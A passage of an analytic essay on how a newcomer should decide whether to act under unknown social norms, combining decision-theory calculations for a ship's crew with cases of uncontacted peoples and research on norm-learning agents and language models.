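Whether norms are mostly prohibitions is partly a matter of wording. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, describe software agents that learn a community's norms by watching its members. They note that any prohibition can be rewritten as an obligation by negating its effect, so that "don't empty the orchard" becomes "keep apples in the orchard". The practical difference is timing. In their model, a prohibition rules out certain effects at every moment, while an obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, a cleaner agent that finds the river more than 30% polluted has 20 time steps to clean it, and breaks the rule if it does nothing in that time.

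That example also contains the best defence of the premise, because the rule applies only to cleaners. Obligations often attach to a role, such as host, guest or ship's master, whereas many prohibitions apply to anyone who comes near. People expect nothing of a stranger they haven't noticed, but a newcomer can acquire a role just by arriving. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued in *The Gift* (1925) that many societies oblige people to give, to accept and to repay, and that refusing to give or to accept can amount to a declaration of war. If people paddle out to the ship with a basket of fish, the crew may have become guests, and they would then give offence by not accepting it.

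Some psychological evidence supports the claim that norm-holders don't punish omissions. Spranca, Minsk and Baron found in 1991 that people tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act. But some laws do require people to help. Under German criminal law, someone who fails to help at an accident can go to prison for up to a year, and the law of the sea requires a ship's master to assist people in danger if he can do so without seriously endangering his own ship. English common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so a traveller who assumes that the rule at home applies everywhere will sometimes be wrong.

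States have also punished other states for failing to respond. In 1777 Sultan Muhammad III of Morocco opened his ports to American ships, then waited years for the United States to take up his offer of a treaty. In October 1784 Moroccan corsairs seized the American merchant ship *Betsey*. The sultan's complaint was the Americans' failure to respond, not any hostile act. The two countries concluded a treaty in 1786.

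The third premise, that the status quo is permitted, failed for American merchants in the Mediterranean at about the same time. Before independence, British treaties had covered them. They went on sailing the same routes afterwards, now without a treaty or tribute of their own, and in 1785 Algiers captured two of their ships. Their conduct hadn't changed, but its standing with the norm-holder had. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised a similar worry about agents nobody has observed, who might not welcome delay.)

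Doing nothing is often safer than acting, particularly for a newcomer that nobody has seen yet. But once the norm-holder knows the newcomer is there and expects something of it, the newcomer can no longer assume that doing nothing is safe.

### Adding obligations to the decision rule

Let q be the probability that holding back breaks an obligation, and M the loss if it does. Staying aboard is then worth −C − qM instead of −C, and the crew should land when

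p × (B + L) < B + C + q × M

With a week's water left (B = 10, L = 300, C = 5), the break-even probability was 4.8%. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 3% chance that the people ashore require visitors to land and greet them, and that failing to do so would do as much harm as a forbidden landing, so that M = 300. The right-hand side rises from 15 to 24, and the break-even probability rises to 7.7%. When the casks are nearly dry and C = 200, the same 3% chance raises the break-even probability only from 67.7% to 70.6%. A possible obligation therefore makes the most difference to a newcomer with few other reasons to land. A crew that needs nothing from the shore (B = C = 0) should still land if p is below 3%.

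Only obligations that the act would fulfil belong in q. If the people ashore expect tribute and the crew would bring no tribute when landing for water, the crew breaks that obligation whether it lands or not, so the loss does not affect the comparison.

When M equals L, the decision depends roughly on the gap between p and q. The crew with a week's water should land unless p exceeds q by about five percentage points. A crew that assigned both the same probability should therefore land, but assigning equal probabilities is itself a guess, even for a crew with no idea about either. Most people who have been strangers somewhere would think the residents more likely to object to a boat on their beach than to insist on one.

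Obligations have a more dramatic effect on the two rules that do without probabilities. With C = 5, maximin and minimax regret both kept the crew aboard. Once the crew lists the possibility that landing is required, the outcomes are:

| Option | Landing forbidden | Landing optional | Landing required | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | −300 | +10 | +10 | −300 | 295 |
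| Stay aboard | −5 | −5 | −305 | −305 | 315 |

Under both rules, the crew now goes ashore, however unlikely the obligation is. If M were 250 instead of 300, the crew would again stay aboard under both. The choice depends entirely on which of two imagined disasters the crew considers slightly worse, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to row into an unknown bay.

### Three ways of doing nothing

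"Holding back" can also mean at least three things for the crew of a ship already in the bay, depending on the baseline, which is the course of events that counts as doing nothing. The crew can make no new move, staying at anchor and sending no boats. It can carry on as before, perhaps making another trip to the stream it has used all week. Or it can sail away.

Different ways of doing nothing can break different norms. A visiting crew that stays at anchor may offend people who expect a greeting, and one that continues its trips to the stream may break a restriction imposed since the last trip. Leaving may also give offence if the crew has accepted gifts and not repaid them, even though it seems the most complete way of doing nothing.

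Withdrawal can also be deadly for people who have come to depend on the newcomer. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, describe missionaries who nursed the newly contacted Yora of Peru for up to six months and then went on leave. Dozens of people died within a few weeks. Many people also died in an Ache community in 1975 when missionaries took a holiday after a year of providing care. By staying and nursing people, the missionaries had taken on a duty of care that they would not have had if they had never come.

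The practical remedy is to value each alternative to landing separately instead of grouping them as "doing nothing". Suppose that staying at anchor brings a certain loss of 5 and a 15% chance of losing a further 300 by breaking an obligation, while sailing away brings a certain loss of 40 and a 0.5% chance of the same further loss. The expected value is then −50 for staying and −41.5 for leaving. Landing has to beat leaving, the better of the two, so its risk p must be below 16.6%. If the crew had compared landing only with staying at anchor, it would have accepted a risk of up to 19.4%.

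This helps the crew choose, but they still don't know which baseline the norm-holder uses. Sailors may think a ship at anchor is doing nothing, while people on the beach see an intruder that arrived yesterday and hasn't left. Even silence toward extraterrestrials may not count as inaction. In *First contact with aliens could end in colonization and genocide*, Shorter, TallBear and Lempert (2023) regard listening for alien signals without permission as already a phase of contact.

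### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with uncertain dangers, mostly in environmental and health policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version only removes an excuse for delay. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further by calling for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Under this stronger version, the crew in the water landing example would have to stay aboard until it had shown that landing was allowed.

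The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others without treatment, so the principle counts against both approving the drug and withholding it. The crew can't prove that landing is harmless, but it can't prove that staying in the bay is harmless either. Sunstein thinks the principle only seems to give guidance because people overlook some of the risks. They notice what might go wrong with a change more readily than what is wrong with the present state.

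Finding out more before acting isn't always safe. A summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes an Oxford project to supplement or replace the precautionary principle. According to the summary, investigating a danger can itself be a source of catastrophic risk, as with geoengineering experiments, and the principle ignores moral uncertainty, although many decisions depend more on ethical questions than on the remaining scientific ones.

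In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), Stephen Gardiner answers objections of Sunstein's kind by confining the principle to situations where maximin is reasonable. He takes three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing anything else. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which rules out merely imagined disasters. A crew with a week's water, another stream nearby and no sign that anyone expects a visit plausibly meets all four conditions and should stay aboard. If the crew has good reason to think that the people ashore expect a greeting, staying aboard no longer guarantees anything, and the principle doesn't apply.

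Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), keeps a broader principle but adds a consistency test. Each version of the principle specifies how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution should follow. A version can't justify a precaution if the same standards would also rule that precaution out. If the mere possibility of an attack rules out landing, it also rules out staying in the bay, so this version is useless to the crew. If the standard is an actual sign of danger, a crew that has seen people brandishing spears at its boat, but nothing to suggest that a greeting is expected, can consistently keep away from the beach. Where several precautions pass the test, Steel prefers the least burdensome.

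Both replies to Sunstein succeed, but neither restores a general presumption in favour of inaction. A newcomer has to show that holding back is safer, using evidence about what the norm-holder expects. When the norms are opaque, there may be very little such evidence.

### Isolated peoples

Governments face a real and much harder version of this choice with peoples who live apart from outsiders. Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples' rights, counts 196 such groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026). It calls them uncontacted, meaning that they avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them, though they may know that the outside world exists. Here the outsiders are the newcomers. Brazil, Peru and Colombia have a policy of initiating contact only in emergencies.

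The main reason to hold back is what happened when outsiders made contact. For decades, until it changed course in the late 1980s, Brazil sent out missions to do so. The Nambikwara lost 90% of their population between 1948 and 1956, and the Xokleng of Santa Catarina lost about three quarters or more of theirs in two years, according to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*. Walker and colleagues compiled records of 117 epidemics that killed over 11,000 people in 59 Amazonian societies between 1875 and 2008. In the median case, disease struck a population of 180 and killed 32 people, or 18%, within a year, while the worst epidemic killed 97%.

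A second reason is self-determination. SAPIENS's *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* traces the current consensus to the 2007 United Nations declaration on indigenous rights, which people now read as giving uncontacted groups a right to be left alone.

In June 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill challenged this policy in a *Science* editorial, *Protecting isolated tribes*. According to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, they argued that isolation can't last because loggers, miners and drug smugglers are already pushing into these territories, so a government that refuses to make contact leaves it to happen by accident. They wanted planned contact, with enough food, a system for monitoring people's health, and doctors and interpreters who would stay for at least a year.

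They had evidence that contact had become less deadly. In the epidemic records, the death rate falls over time, and the statistical model predicts 10% for a contact made in 2015, against 24% for one in 1963. Good care can lower the death rate further. After one Ache band made contact in 1978, one person in 25 died of contact-related causes, and among the 35 people of another Ache group, contacted in 1979, nobody did. But the evidence for the downward trend includes little recent data. Only four of the epidemics date from after 2000, and two of those were hepatitis, which rarely kills. The records also cover only epidemics, so they can't be used to estimate how often contact led to none.

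A year later, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) tested the claim that isolation is failing. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, they used satellite images to measure the forest that eight isolated groups had cleared for villages and gardens over 10 to 14 years. One group, estimated from the images at about 400 people, was clearly growing. The other seven, each estimated at fewer than 120, showed no sizable growth. For populations that aren't growing, the researchers recommend well-organised contact where possible, and better protection and planning where it isn't. They recommend leaving growing groups alone under remote surveillance.

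The images support the finding that most of the groups are small. They are weaker evidence that the groups are dying out, since cleared land is an indirect measure and people under pressure may give up gardening for hunting and gathering. The study acknowledges this limitation but describes it as unlikely to change the result. It also reports that people interviewed after contact all said fear of extermination and slavery was the main reason for their isolation. These interviews exclude people who died after contact and people who still refuse it.

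The editorial drew fierce replies. Survival International (2015) said that the editorial's own examples of contact had been catastrophic. Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don't Need the Protection of Western Anthropologists* attacked the claim that tribes with "full information" would be unlikely to choose isolation, since full information would include knowledge of disease, violence and the loss of their land. Feather (2015), in *Isolated tribes*, argued that oil companies, loggers and governments would take over any programme of controlled contact for their own ends. In a letter printed beside his, the anthropologist John Bodley added that contact could leave the tribes among the world's poor. A platform of Peruvian indigenous federations, quoted in Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, called the proposal arrogant and irresponsible.

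The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Feather agrees with Walker and Hill that these peoples have slim chances unless governments protect them far better. He points out that Peru, which supposedly leaves them alone, had opened roughly a third of the Yora's protected area to gas extraction. The baseline problem arises again here, because "leaving them alone" can mean carrying on as before, with the drilling, or keeping everyone out, which takes guards, money and political will. Neither side defends the drilling, but they disagree about whether a government that has failed to guard a boundary could be trusted to keep doctors in the forest for years. The deaths after the missionaries' holidays suggest that making such a commitment and only partly keeping it may be worse than not making it.

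By a rough calculation, if contact kills 10% of a group of 100, it saves lives on balance only if it lowers the group's chance of dying out by more than ten percentage points. At the older death rate of 24%, the reduction would have to exceed 24 points, and with near-perfect care almost any reduction would be enough. None of the studies estimates that reduction. The calculation also leaves out who should decide, which for Feather is the whole question. Malik (2011), in *No Contact*, raises that question too, but he also asks whether shielding people from modernity does them good. He quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Norman Geras, in which humans on a distant world, far ahead of us technologically, have detected us and could visit. The question is whether they owe it to us to stay away. Anyone who would want a say in the answer has some reason to side with Feather, though we could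 hardly give our view without some kind of contact.

As in the newcomer's problem, acting and holding back can both be fatal, and neither mistake can be undone. But this case differs in two ways. First, the main danger is infection, which would kill people even if they welcomed the visitors and no norm forbade contact, so a low p does little to make contact safe. Second, many of these peoples make their wishes fairly plain, so the norm against approaching them isn't opaque. Walker and colleagues mention that the people of the one growing group come out and shoot arrows at passing aircraft. The others hide, which is harder to interpret because they may be refusing all contact or may only be afraid of being killed.

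### North Sentinel Island

The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Andamans, have made it clearer than most peoples that they want to be left alone. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, an Indian helicopter flew over to see whether they had survived, and an islander aimed a bow and arrow at it. In 2006 islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore while the men slept. The men had been fishing there illegally, but they landed by accident, and the islanders had little way of knowing that.

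In November 2018 the American missionary John Allen Chau went to the island to convert its people. On an early attempt an arrow struck the Bible he was carrying. He went back, and the islanders killed him. He may not have known their other rules, but they had already shown him, about as clearly as people can without a shared language, that he was not allowed there.

Another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed on 29 March 2025, after two failed attempts. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?* (2026), he blew a whistle offshore for about an hour, spent five minutes on the beach, and left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut. Indian police arrested him two days later under a 1956 regulation that closes the island to outsiders, and he eventually paid a fine of 15,000 rupees, about $161. He argued that he was vaccinated against flu and measles and that nobody catches a disease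 from being looked at. But his whistling was meant to attract the islanders, and it could have drawn them close enough to catch something. He left unharmed, but this is weak evidence that the islanders tolerate visitors, since they may not have noticed him.

Even here, the islanders' response to outsiders has varied. In 1991 some of them waded out and took coconuts from the hands of Indian anthropologists. India ended such visits later in the decade. The risk of infecting the islanders was a good reason to stop, whatever they wanted, and they have since shot arrows at outsiders, which gives no reason to resume the visits.

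A policy of holding back is harder to apply when the other side approaches first. On 16 November 2026, about twenty isolated Awá came to a government post near the village of Tawari in north-eastern Brazil. They apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Their Guajajara neighbours gave them the food. Residents also said the Awá had lost a lot of weight, especially the children and the old, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA pela 1ª vez* (2026). Nobody has established why the Awá came, but Survival International suspects that intruders have made food harder to find.

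Sending the Awá away hungry would also have been an act, and quite possibly a breach of what they expected of neighbours. Giving them food brought them near people who might infect them. The government sent health workers, kept its policy of not seeking contact, and cautioned that a brief encounter doesn't mean a group has given up its isolation. Some of the Awá were still meeting with the Guajajara four days later, according to MetroToday's *Gli Awá chiedono cibo, il Brasile attiva la protezione sanitaria* (2026).

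## Inferring unknown rules from what can be observed

The decision rule for the water landing needs two probabilities, p that landing breaks a prohibition and q that staying away breaks an obligation. So far the crew has had to guess both. It could instead spend a day watching the shore, since people who live under a rule show something of it in what they do and avoid. (Asking the norm-holder, or testing a rule on purpose, is a separate matter that comes next.)

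### The empty grove

Suppose a grove stands near the landing place, and the crew thinks there is a 5% chance that crossing it is forbidden. During one afternoon, the crew sees 20 people pass the grove, and none of them crosses it. The crew can update its estimate using Bayes' theorem, which raises or lowers the probability of each possibility according to how probable it made the observation.

If crossing is forbidden and everyone obeys, the probability that nobody crosses is 1. If crossing is allowed and each person would cross with probability 10%, independently of the others, the probability that none of the 20 does so is 0.9^20, or 12.2%. So

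P(forbidden | nobody crossed) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.122) ≈ 30%

If each person would instead cross an open grove with probability only 1%, because nothing in it interests them, the probability that nobody crosses is 0.99^20, or 81.8%, and the posterior (the probability after the observation) is only about 6%. The crew has seen the same thing in both cases, but avoidance is evidence of a rule only where people had a reason to do what they avoided. To become 95% sure of a ban, the crew would have to watch 56 people in the first case and 586 in the second.

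The calculation also assumes that the 20 people chose their routes independently. If they were all following one guide, the crew has seen only one choice, and the posterior is about 5.5%.

People can also avoid a grove for reasons other than a rule. Suppose the crew thinks a wasps' nest is as likely as a ban, at 5% each, and that either would keep everybody out. After 20 people have gone round, each explanation has a probability of about 24%. Watching more people raises both figures equally, so neither can go above 50%, and the crew can't work out from route choices alone which explanation is right.

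Seeing somebody cross would be more useful. Suppose one person in a hundred crosses even when it is forbidden. If exactly one of the 20 crosses, the probability of a ban falls from 5% to about 3%. The crew should then watch what happens to that person. Suppose crossing forbidden ground provokes visible anger half the time, while crossing permitted ground coincides with unrelated anger one time in a hundred. Anger then raises the probability of a ban to 62%, and a peaceful crossing lowers it to 1.6%. If the stakes are those of the landing with a week's water, where the break-even probability was 4.8%, the peaceful crossing changes the crew's decision. The empty grove doesn't change it, because the crew should stay out at both 5% and 30%.

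Even a peaceful crossing shows only that this person may cross. The residents may apply a different rule to strangers.

### Sixty-eight possible rules

A real newcomer has to consider many possible rules at once. Oldenburg and Tan's software agents do this in a simulated world of apple orchards beside a river, where the apples regrow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Some rules apply only to one of these roles. Three experienced agents follow five rules, and a learner watches them for 300 time steps.

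The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate rules and gives each a probability of 5%. For each candidate, it works out how an agent that wanted apples but obeyed the rule would behave, and compares this with what the others do. It assumes that everyone has the same rules and already knows them. To keep the calculation manageable, it tests each rule as if it were the only one.

The learner acquired most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier programs that learned from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions. It did worst on the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, to which it assigned a probability of only 40% at the end. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to infer that no such rule existed.

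The learner also inferred far too many rules. By the end it had learnt 83% of the rules in force, but only 32% of the rules it had learnt were in force. Some of the extra rules were harmless, since an obligation to clean the river at 30% dirt also covers a river at 40%. Others were real mistakes, such as the rule it sometimes inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Nobody had the opportunity to move in those conditions because cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Inferring that a grove is forbidden when nobody wanted to cross it is the same kind of mistake.

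To act on its beliefs, an agent should in principle weight the loss from breaking each rule by the probability that the rule exists, as the crew does with p × L. But this is impractical for every possible combination of 68 rules, so Oldenburg and Tan use two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys the rules it thinks are at least 95% likely and ignores the rest. With sampling, it draws a set of rules at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. If it thinks a rule is 30% likely, it therefore obeys that rule about 30% of the time.

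Neither shortcut suits a newcomer that fears breaking a taboo. With a 95% threshold, the agent ignores a prohibition that is 90% likely, and with sampling, it regularly breaks rules that may well exist. But lowering the threshold to the crew's 4.8% would be worse. All 68 candidate rules start at a probability of 5%, so the agent would obey all of them before it had seen anything. The list includes rules against moving while facing north, east, south and west, so the agent could never take a step. A very cautious newcomer needs a short list of plausible rules or a separate estimate of how bad each breach would be.

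Obligations were harder to learn than prohibitions. In another experiment, agents died and new ones replaced them. A ban on picking apples where few were left survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations didn't pass on reliably even when agents lived for 600. This was partly because many obligations belonged to a role that only two agents held at a time, so a new agent had only one other to learn from. A stranger on a beach is worse off, because there may be no other strangers to watch. The crew may therefore learn much about p from watching the shore but very little about q.

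### Knowing what people want

The grove calculation depends on how likely people would be to cross if they were free to. One way to estimate this is to find out what they are trying to do. If they are carrying water home and the grove lies on the direct route, 20 detours are strong evidence that something is keeping them out.

Inverse constraint learning turns this idea into a procedure. It developed from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers goals from observed behaviour. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the older method can't distinguish places people avoid because they are forbidden from places that merely offer nothing. Their program is given the goal. It works out how an agent would pursue that goal without restrictions, then penalises whatever this agent does that the demonstrators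 don't. It plans again with those penalties and repeats the comparison. They tested it on a simple grid, five simulated robot tasks and a traffic simulation, and report that it did better than earlier methods.

Its main limit is that it needs somebody to supply the goal and demonstrators who obey the rules. A crew that wrongly assumes people want to get home quickly will treat every walk taken for pleasure as evidence of a taboo. The program also can't distinguish an unknown hazard, such as the wasps, from a ban, because it would assign a penalty to either.

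*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a way to infer norms from behaviour without knowing people's goals in advance. The observer first identifies the goal from the actions it sees, then lists the other ways of reaching it. Steps that appear in those alternatives but that nobody takes may be prohibited, and steps that people take every time may be obligatory. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change in London but never do, there may be a rule against passing through London. The method was designed for societies in which people mostly comply, where it may take a very long time to observe a punishment.

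The weakness of Oren and Meneguzzi's method is its assumption that everyone chooses from the same fixed set of plans, and that the observer knows this set. A sailor who doesn't know that the islanders could fish from canoes won't find it odd that they never do. The basic version also permanently removes a prohibition from its list as soon as anyone breaks it, so it would classify theft as allowed after a single theft. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore describe an extension that can handle violations.

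### Traces in the surroundings

Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that a newcomer can learn something about people's preferences even when nobody is about, because people have already arranged the place to suit themselves. In their main example, a robot has to cross a room with a fragile vase in the middle. The vase is intact, although somebody has been walking through the room. The robot's program works backwards from the state of the room to the preferences that would have led a person to leave it like this, and infers that the person took the trouble to walk round the vase.

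To do this, the program needs information about how the room works and roughly how long people have been using it. The vase must also have been in the way. In one test, it stood away from the person's route, and the program learned nothing about whether it mattered. The same problem arises with the grove, except that the observer there has not had an afternoon to watch people and judge where they were going.

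The method also recovers what people like, which is only a rough guide to what they would punish. A weeded path through the grove would be fairly good evidence that people may walk there, but it doesn't show who may. Some rules leave no trace, as with the beach in the Bay of Islands. Ownership is also hard to infer from an empty hut, which looks much the same whether its owner has gone for good or will be back next season.

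### Language models as newcomers

Language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text, so they start out with a great deal of information about customs that people have written about. With opaque norms, a model has to infer a rule that its training text didn't include. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether models can do this with 48 invented rules, such as including a certain symbol or writing "brimble" instead of "because".

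Two models that knew the rule discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer that didn't. If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the other two shared their reasoning, which made the newcomer more likely to answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." A newcomer that could look back at its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it used Claude Sonnet, a much larger model. Adding a separate component to work out the rule and edit the newcomer's messages helped considerably, though the results varied with the type of rule and the model the component used.

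Wynn and colleagues then gave the insiders personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the versions that followed the real rule best also copied the most habits. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the component's description of it added another symbol and two words that were only habits. Components designed to focus on sanctions copied habits somewhat less.

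A newcomer that can't tell rules from pointless habits should copy both if breaking a rule would do far more harm than following a habit. But it should become more selective as the habits become more burdensome, as psychologists have found preschool children do. To test whether models do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the insiders burdensome habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used for the component, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. They conclude that the models imitate without working out which behaviour others enforce.

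That seems a fair reading of the copying results, but the word limit is a less clean test because the newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, and some of the drop may reflect its difficulty in fitting an answer into 200 words. The experiments also used only one set of exam questions, and the newcomer could try again after each refusal, whereas someone facing a taboo may not get a second attempt.

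Another drawback of learning by trial and error, which Alcaraz (2026) emphasises in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, is that nobody can be sure what the agent has learned, including whether it would break a rule deliberately. He combines such learning with advisers that reason about explicitly stated norms. This makes the agent's conduct easier to check, but somebody has to state the norms first, and a newcomer facing opaque norms has no such statement.

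### Why harm is a poor guide

A newcomer can work out some rules by considering what would harm people. The crew can guess, with little or no observation, that it shouldn't foul the stream or take somebody's pig. But many other rules can't be explained by the harm they prevent.

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if following it has no direct material effect on anyone else, as with a dress code. They stress that "silly" rules aren't silly to the people who follow them.

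One example comes from ethnographers who lived among settled Awá in Brazil. The men spent four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They kept the arrows warm in smoke and used only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with shotguns. An observer who cared only about killing game would skip nearly all of this work. But when one man made his arrows much longer and used bright feathers, the others mocked him. Bright feathers were for the ornaments women made for religious rituals. A visitor who had seen the ornaments and copied their colours onto an arrow would have broken the rule.

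Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that "silly" rules, which do nothing in themselves, are useful because they let members see whether their neighbours still enforce rules at all. They simulated groups of 100 agents, who could leave and who benefited from staying only if more than half of the members were willing to punish breaches. When the agents became unsure how many punishers there were, groups with many silly rules that were little burden to follow recovered better. About 75% of groups still existed after 250 periods if agents encountered silly rules nine times as often as important ones, though these groups kept only about half their members. When punishers had in fact become a minority, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when the agents were already confident about one another, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more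 of them shrank and collapsed more often.

A simulation like this shows that silly rules could be useful, but not that real ones exist for this reason. Oldenburg and Tan found that groups of learning agents could also drift into pointless rules without any punishment, including one against moving while facing east. Whatever the origin of such rules, the newcomer should give them a probability well above zero and expect them to differ from place to place. Unlike most important rules, silly ones can vary for no reason, so a crew that has learned the dress code on one island knows little about the dress code on the next.

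Useful rules can look silly as well, because people pass on the rule and forget the reason. In the experiments in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first participants learned that an action, such as eating certain berries, was inadvisable. As people taught one another, they increasingly dropped the explanation and just said not to do it. By the fourth generation, learners thought the action was impermissible and deserved punishment. A crew that asked the fourth generation about the berries might be told firmly not to eat them without learning that they were poisonous.

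### The harmless berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent may learn little from harm, even harm to itself. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, move through a simulated field collecting berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it can't easily tell which one caused the loss.

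Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which makes the user lose 20 points and the target lose 35. In some versions of the game, eating a taboo berry changes an agent's colour, which the other agents can see but it can't. Anyone who punishes a marked agent gains a net 15 points instead of losing 20. Köster and colleagues compared a world with no taboos, a world with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a world with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

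The agents learned to avoid the poison only when eating it was taboo, because the punishment came soon after the mistake. Groups that also had a taboo on the harmless berry earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten equal training periods, although the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The proposed explanation is that the second taboo gave agents more practice at chasing and punishing offenders, which takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate. Once they punished reliably, others learned to comply.

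The evidence for that explanation is good but incomplete. In groups with one taboo, more punishment early on correlated with less poisoning later (−0.79 across 15 populations). In groups with both taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance. The experimenters also chose the taboos and built in the reward for punishing, so the results don't explain how a group would come to forbid a harmless berry.

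A newcomer faces the same punishment for breaking either taboo. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, points out that an agent that hasn't worked out the poisoning can't distinguish the two rules. A harsh response therefore shows that a rule exists but reveals little about whether it protects anyone. Conversely, if an act seems harmless, that is weak evidence that the response to it will be mild.

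### A clean record

A newcomer that has already been acting for some time has its own history to go on. If nothing bad has happened, it is natural to conclude that its acts are allowed. How much this is worth depends on s, the probability that a forbidden act would have brought a visible response by now. Treating the acts as separate chances of a response, after n acts without trouble the probability of a ban is

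P(forbidden | n quiet acts) = p(1 − s)^n / (p(1 − s)^n + 1 − p)

Suppose the crew starts with a probability of a ban of p = 20% and makes 22 trips to a stream without incident. If the inhabitants notice and respond to one forbidden visit in ten, the probability drops to 2.4%. If they respond to one in a hundred, it drops only to about 17%. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence against a ban when breaches usually go unnoticed. Unreliable enforcement also misled the simulated berry eaters. Köster and colleagues note that trial and error becomes slow and difficult when violations go unpunished or are punished late.

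Delay can make a clean record worthless. If the response takes a week to arrive, then s is zero for the first six days, and the crew learns nothing from those quiet days. If Marion died because he had fished in the cove, the response took five days, and he received the feathered crown in the meantime. The most dangerous responses may be among the slowest, since gathering allies for an attack takes longer than shouting at someone.

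A newcomer may also see no sign of having broken a norm because they haven't recognised a sanction. Wynn and colleagues note that people often enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, without explaining what the offender did wrong. A crew might mistake this for shyness, much as the French may have mistaken a sanction for theft.

Other people's records have a worse problem, which is that they leave out anyone who died before reporting. Suppose a hundred crews each land on a different unfamiliar shore, and at half of these shores the inhabitants kill everyone who lands. The fifty crews that come home all describe a friendly welcome, just as they would if every shore were safe. Someone who hears only the reports, and doesn't know how many ships set out, can't tell the two situations apart. A harbour master's list of departures would be far more useful than another fifty reports,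 but it wouldn't show what the missing crews had done wrong, or whether any had simply sunk.

A crew's own survival is better evidence than these stories. Before its first trip to the stream, the crew could have predicted that it was more likely to survive 22 trips if strangers were welcome there. Because it could also have died, it can use the formula above to count its survival as evidence that strangers are welcome.

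It is less clear what observers can infer from a safe past if an earlier disaster would have prevented them from existing. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that humanity is in this position with some catastrophes. Any species that looks back will find that nothing wiped out its ancestors, however common such events are, so the record may make such events seem rarer than they are. Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The disagreement matters a good deal to anyone who takes a long history without trouble from other intelligences as a sign that no rule has been broken.

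When the people who broke a norm are dead, those who hold it may be the only witnesses left. None of Marion's last fishing party left an account, so the story of the forbidden beach comes from Māori. The French side of the quarrel is known only because most of the expedition survived. If both ships had been lost with everyone aboard, the next French captain would have known only that Marion was overdue.

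## Asking, testing and waiting before acting

A crew that has watched the shore and still doesn't know the rule can delay choosing between landing and leaving while it waits for more evidence, asks the people ashore, or tries something smaller than a landing. All three options take time, and asking or trying something smaller may itself break a norm.

### The value of waiting

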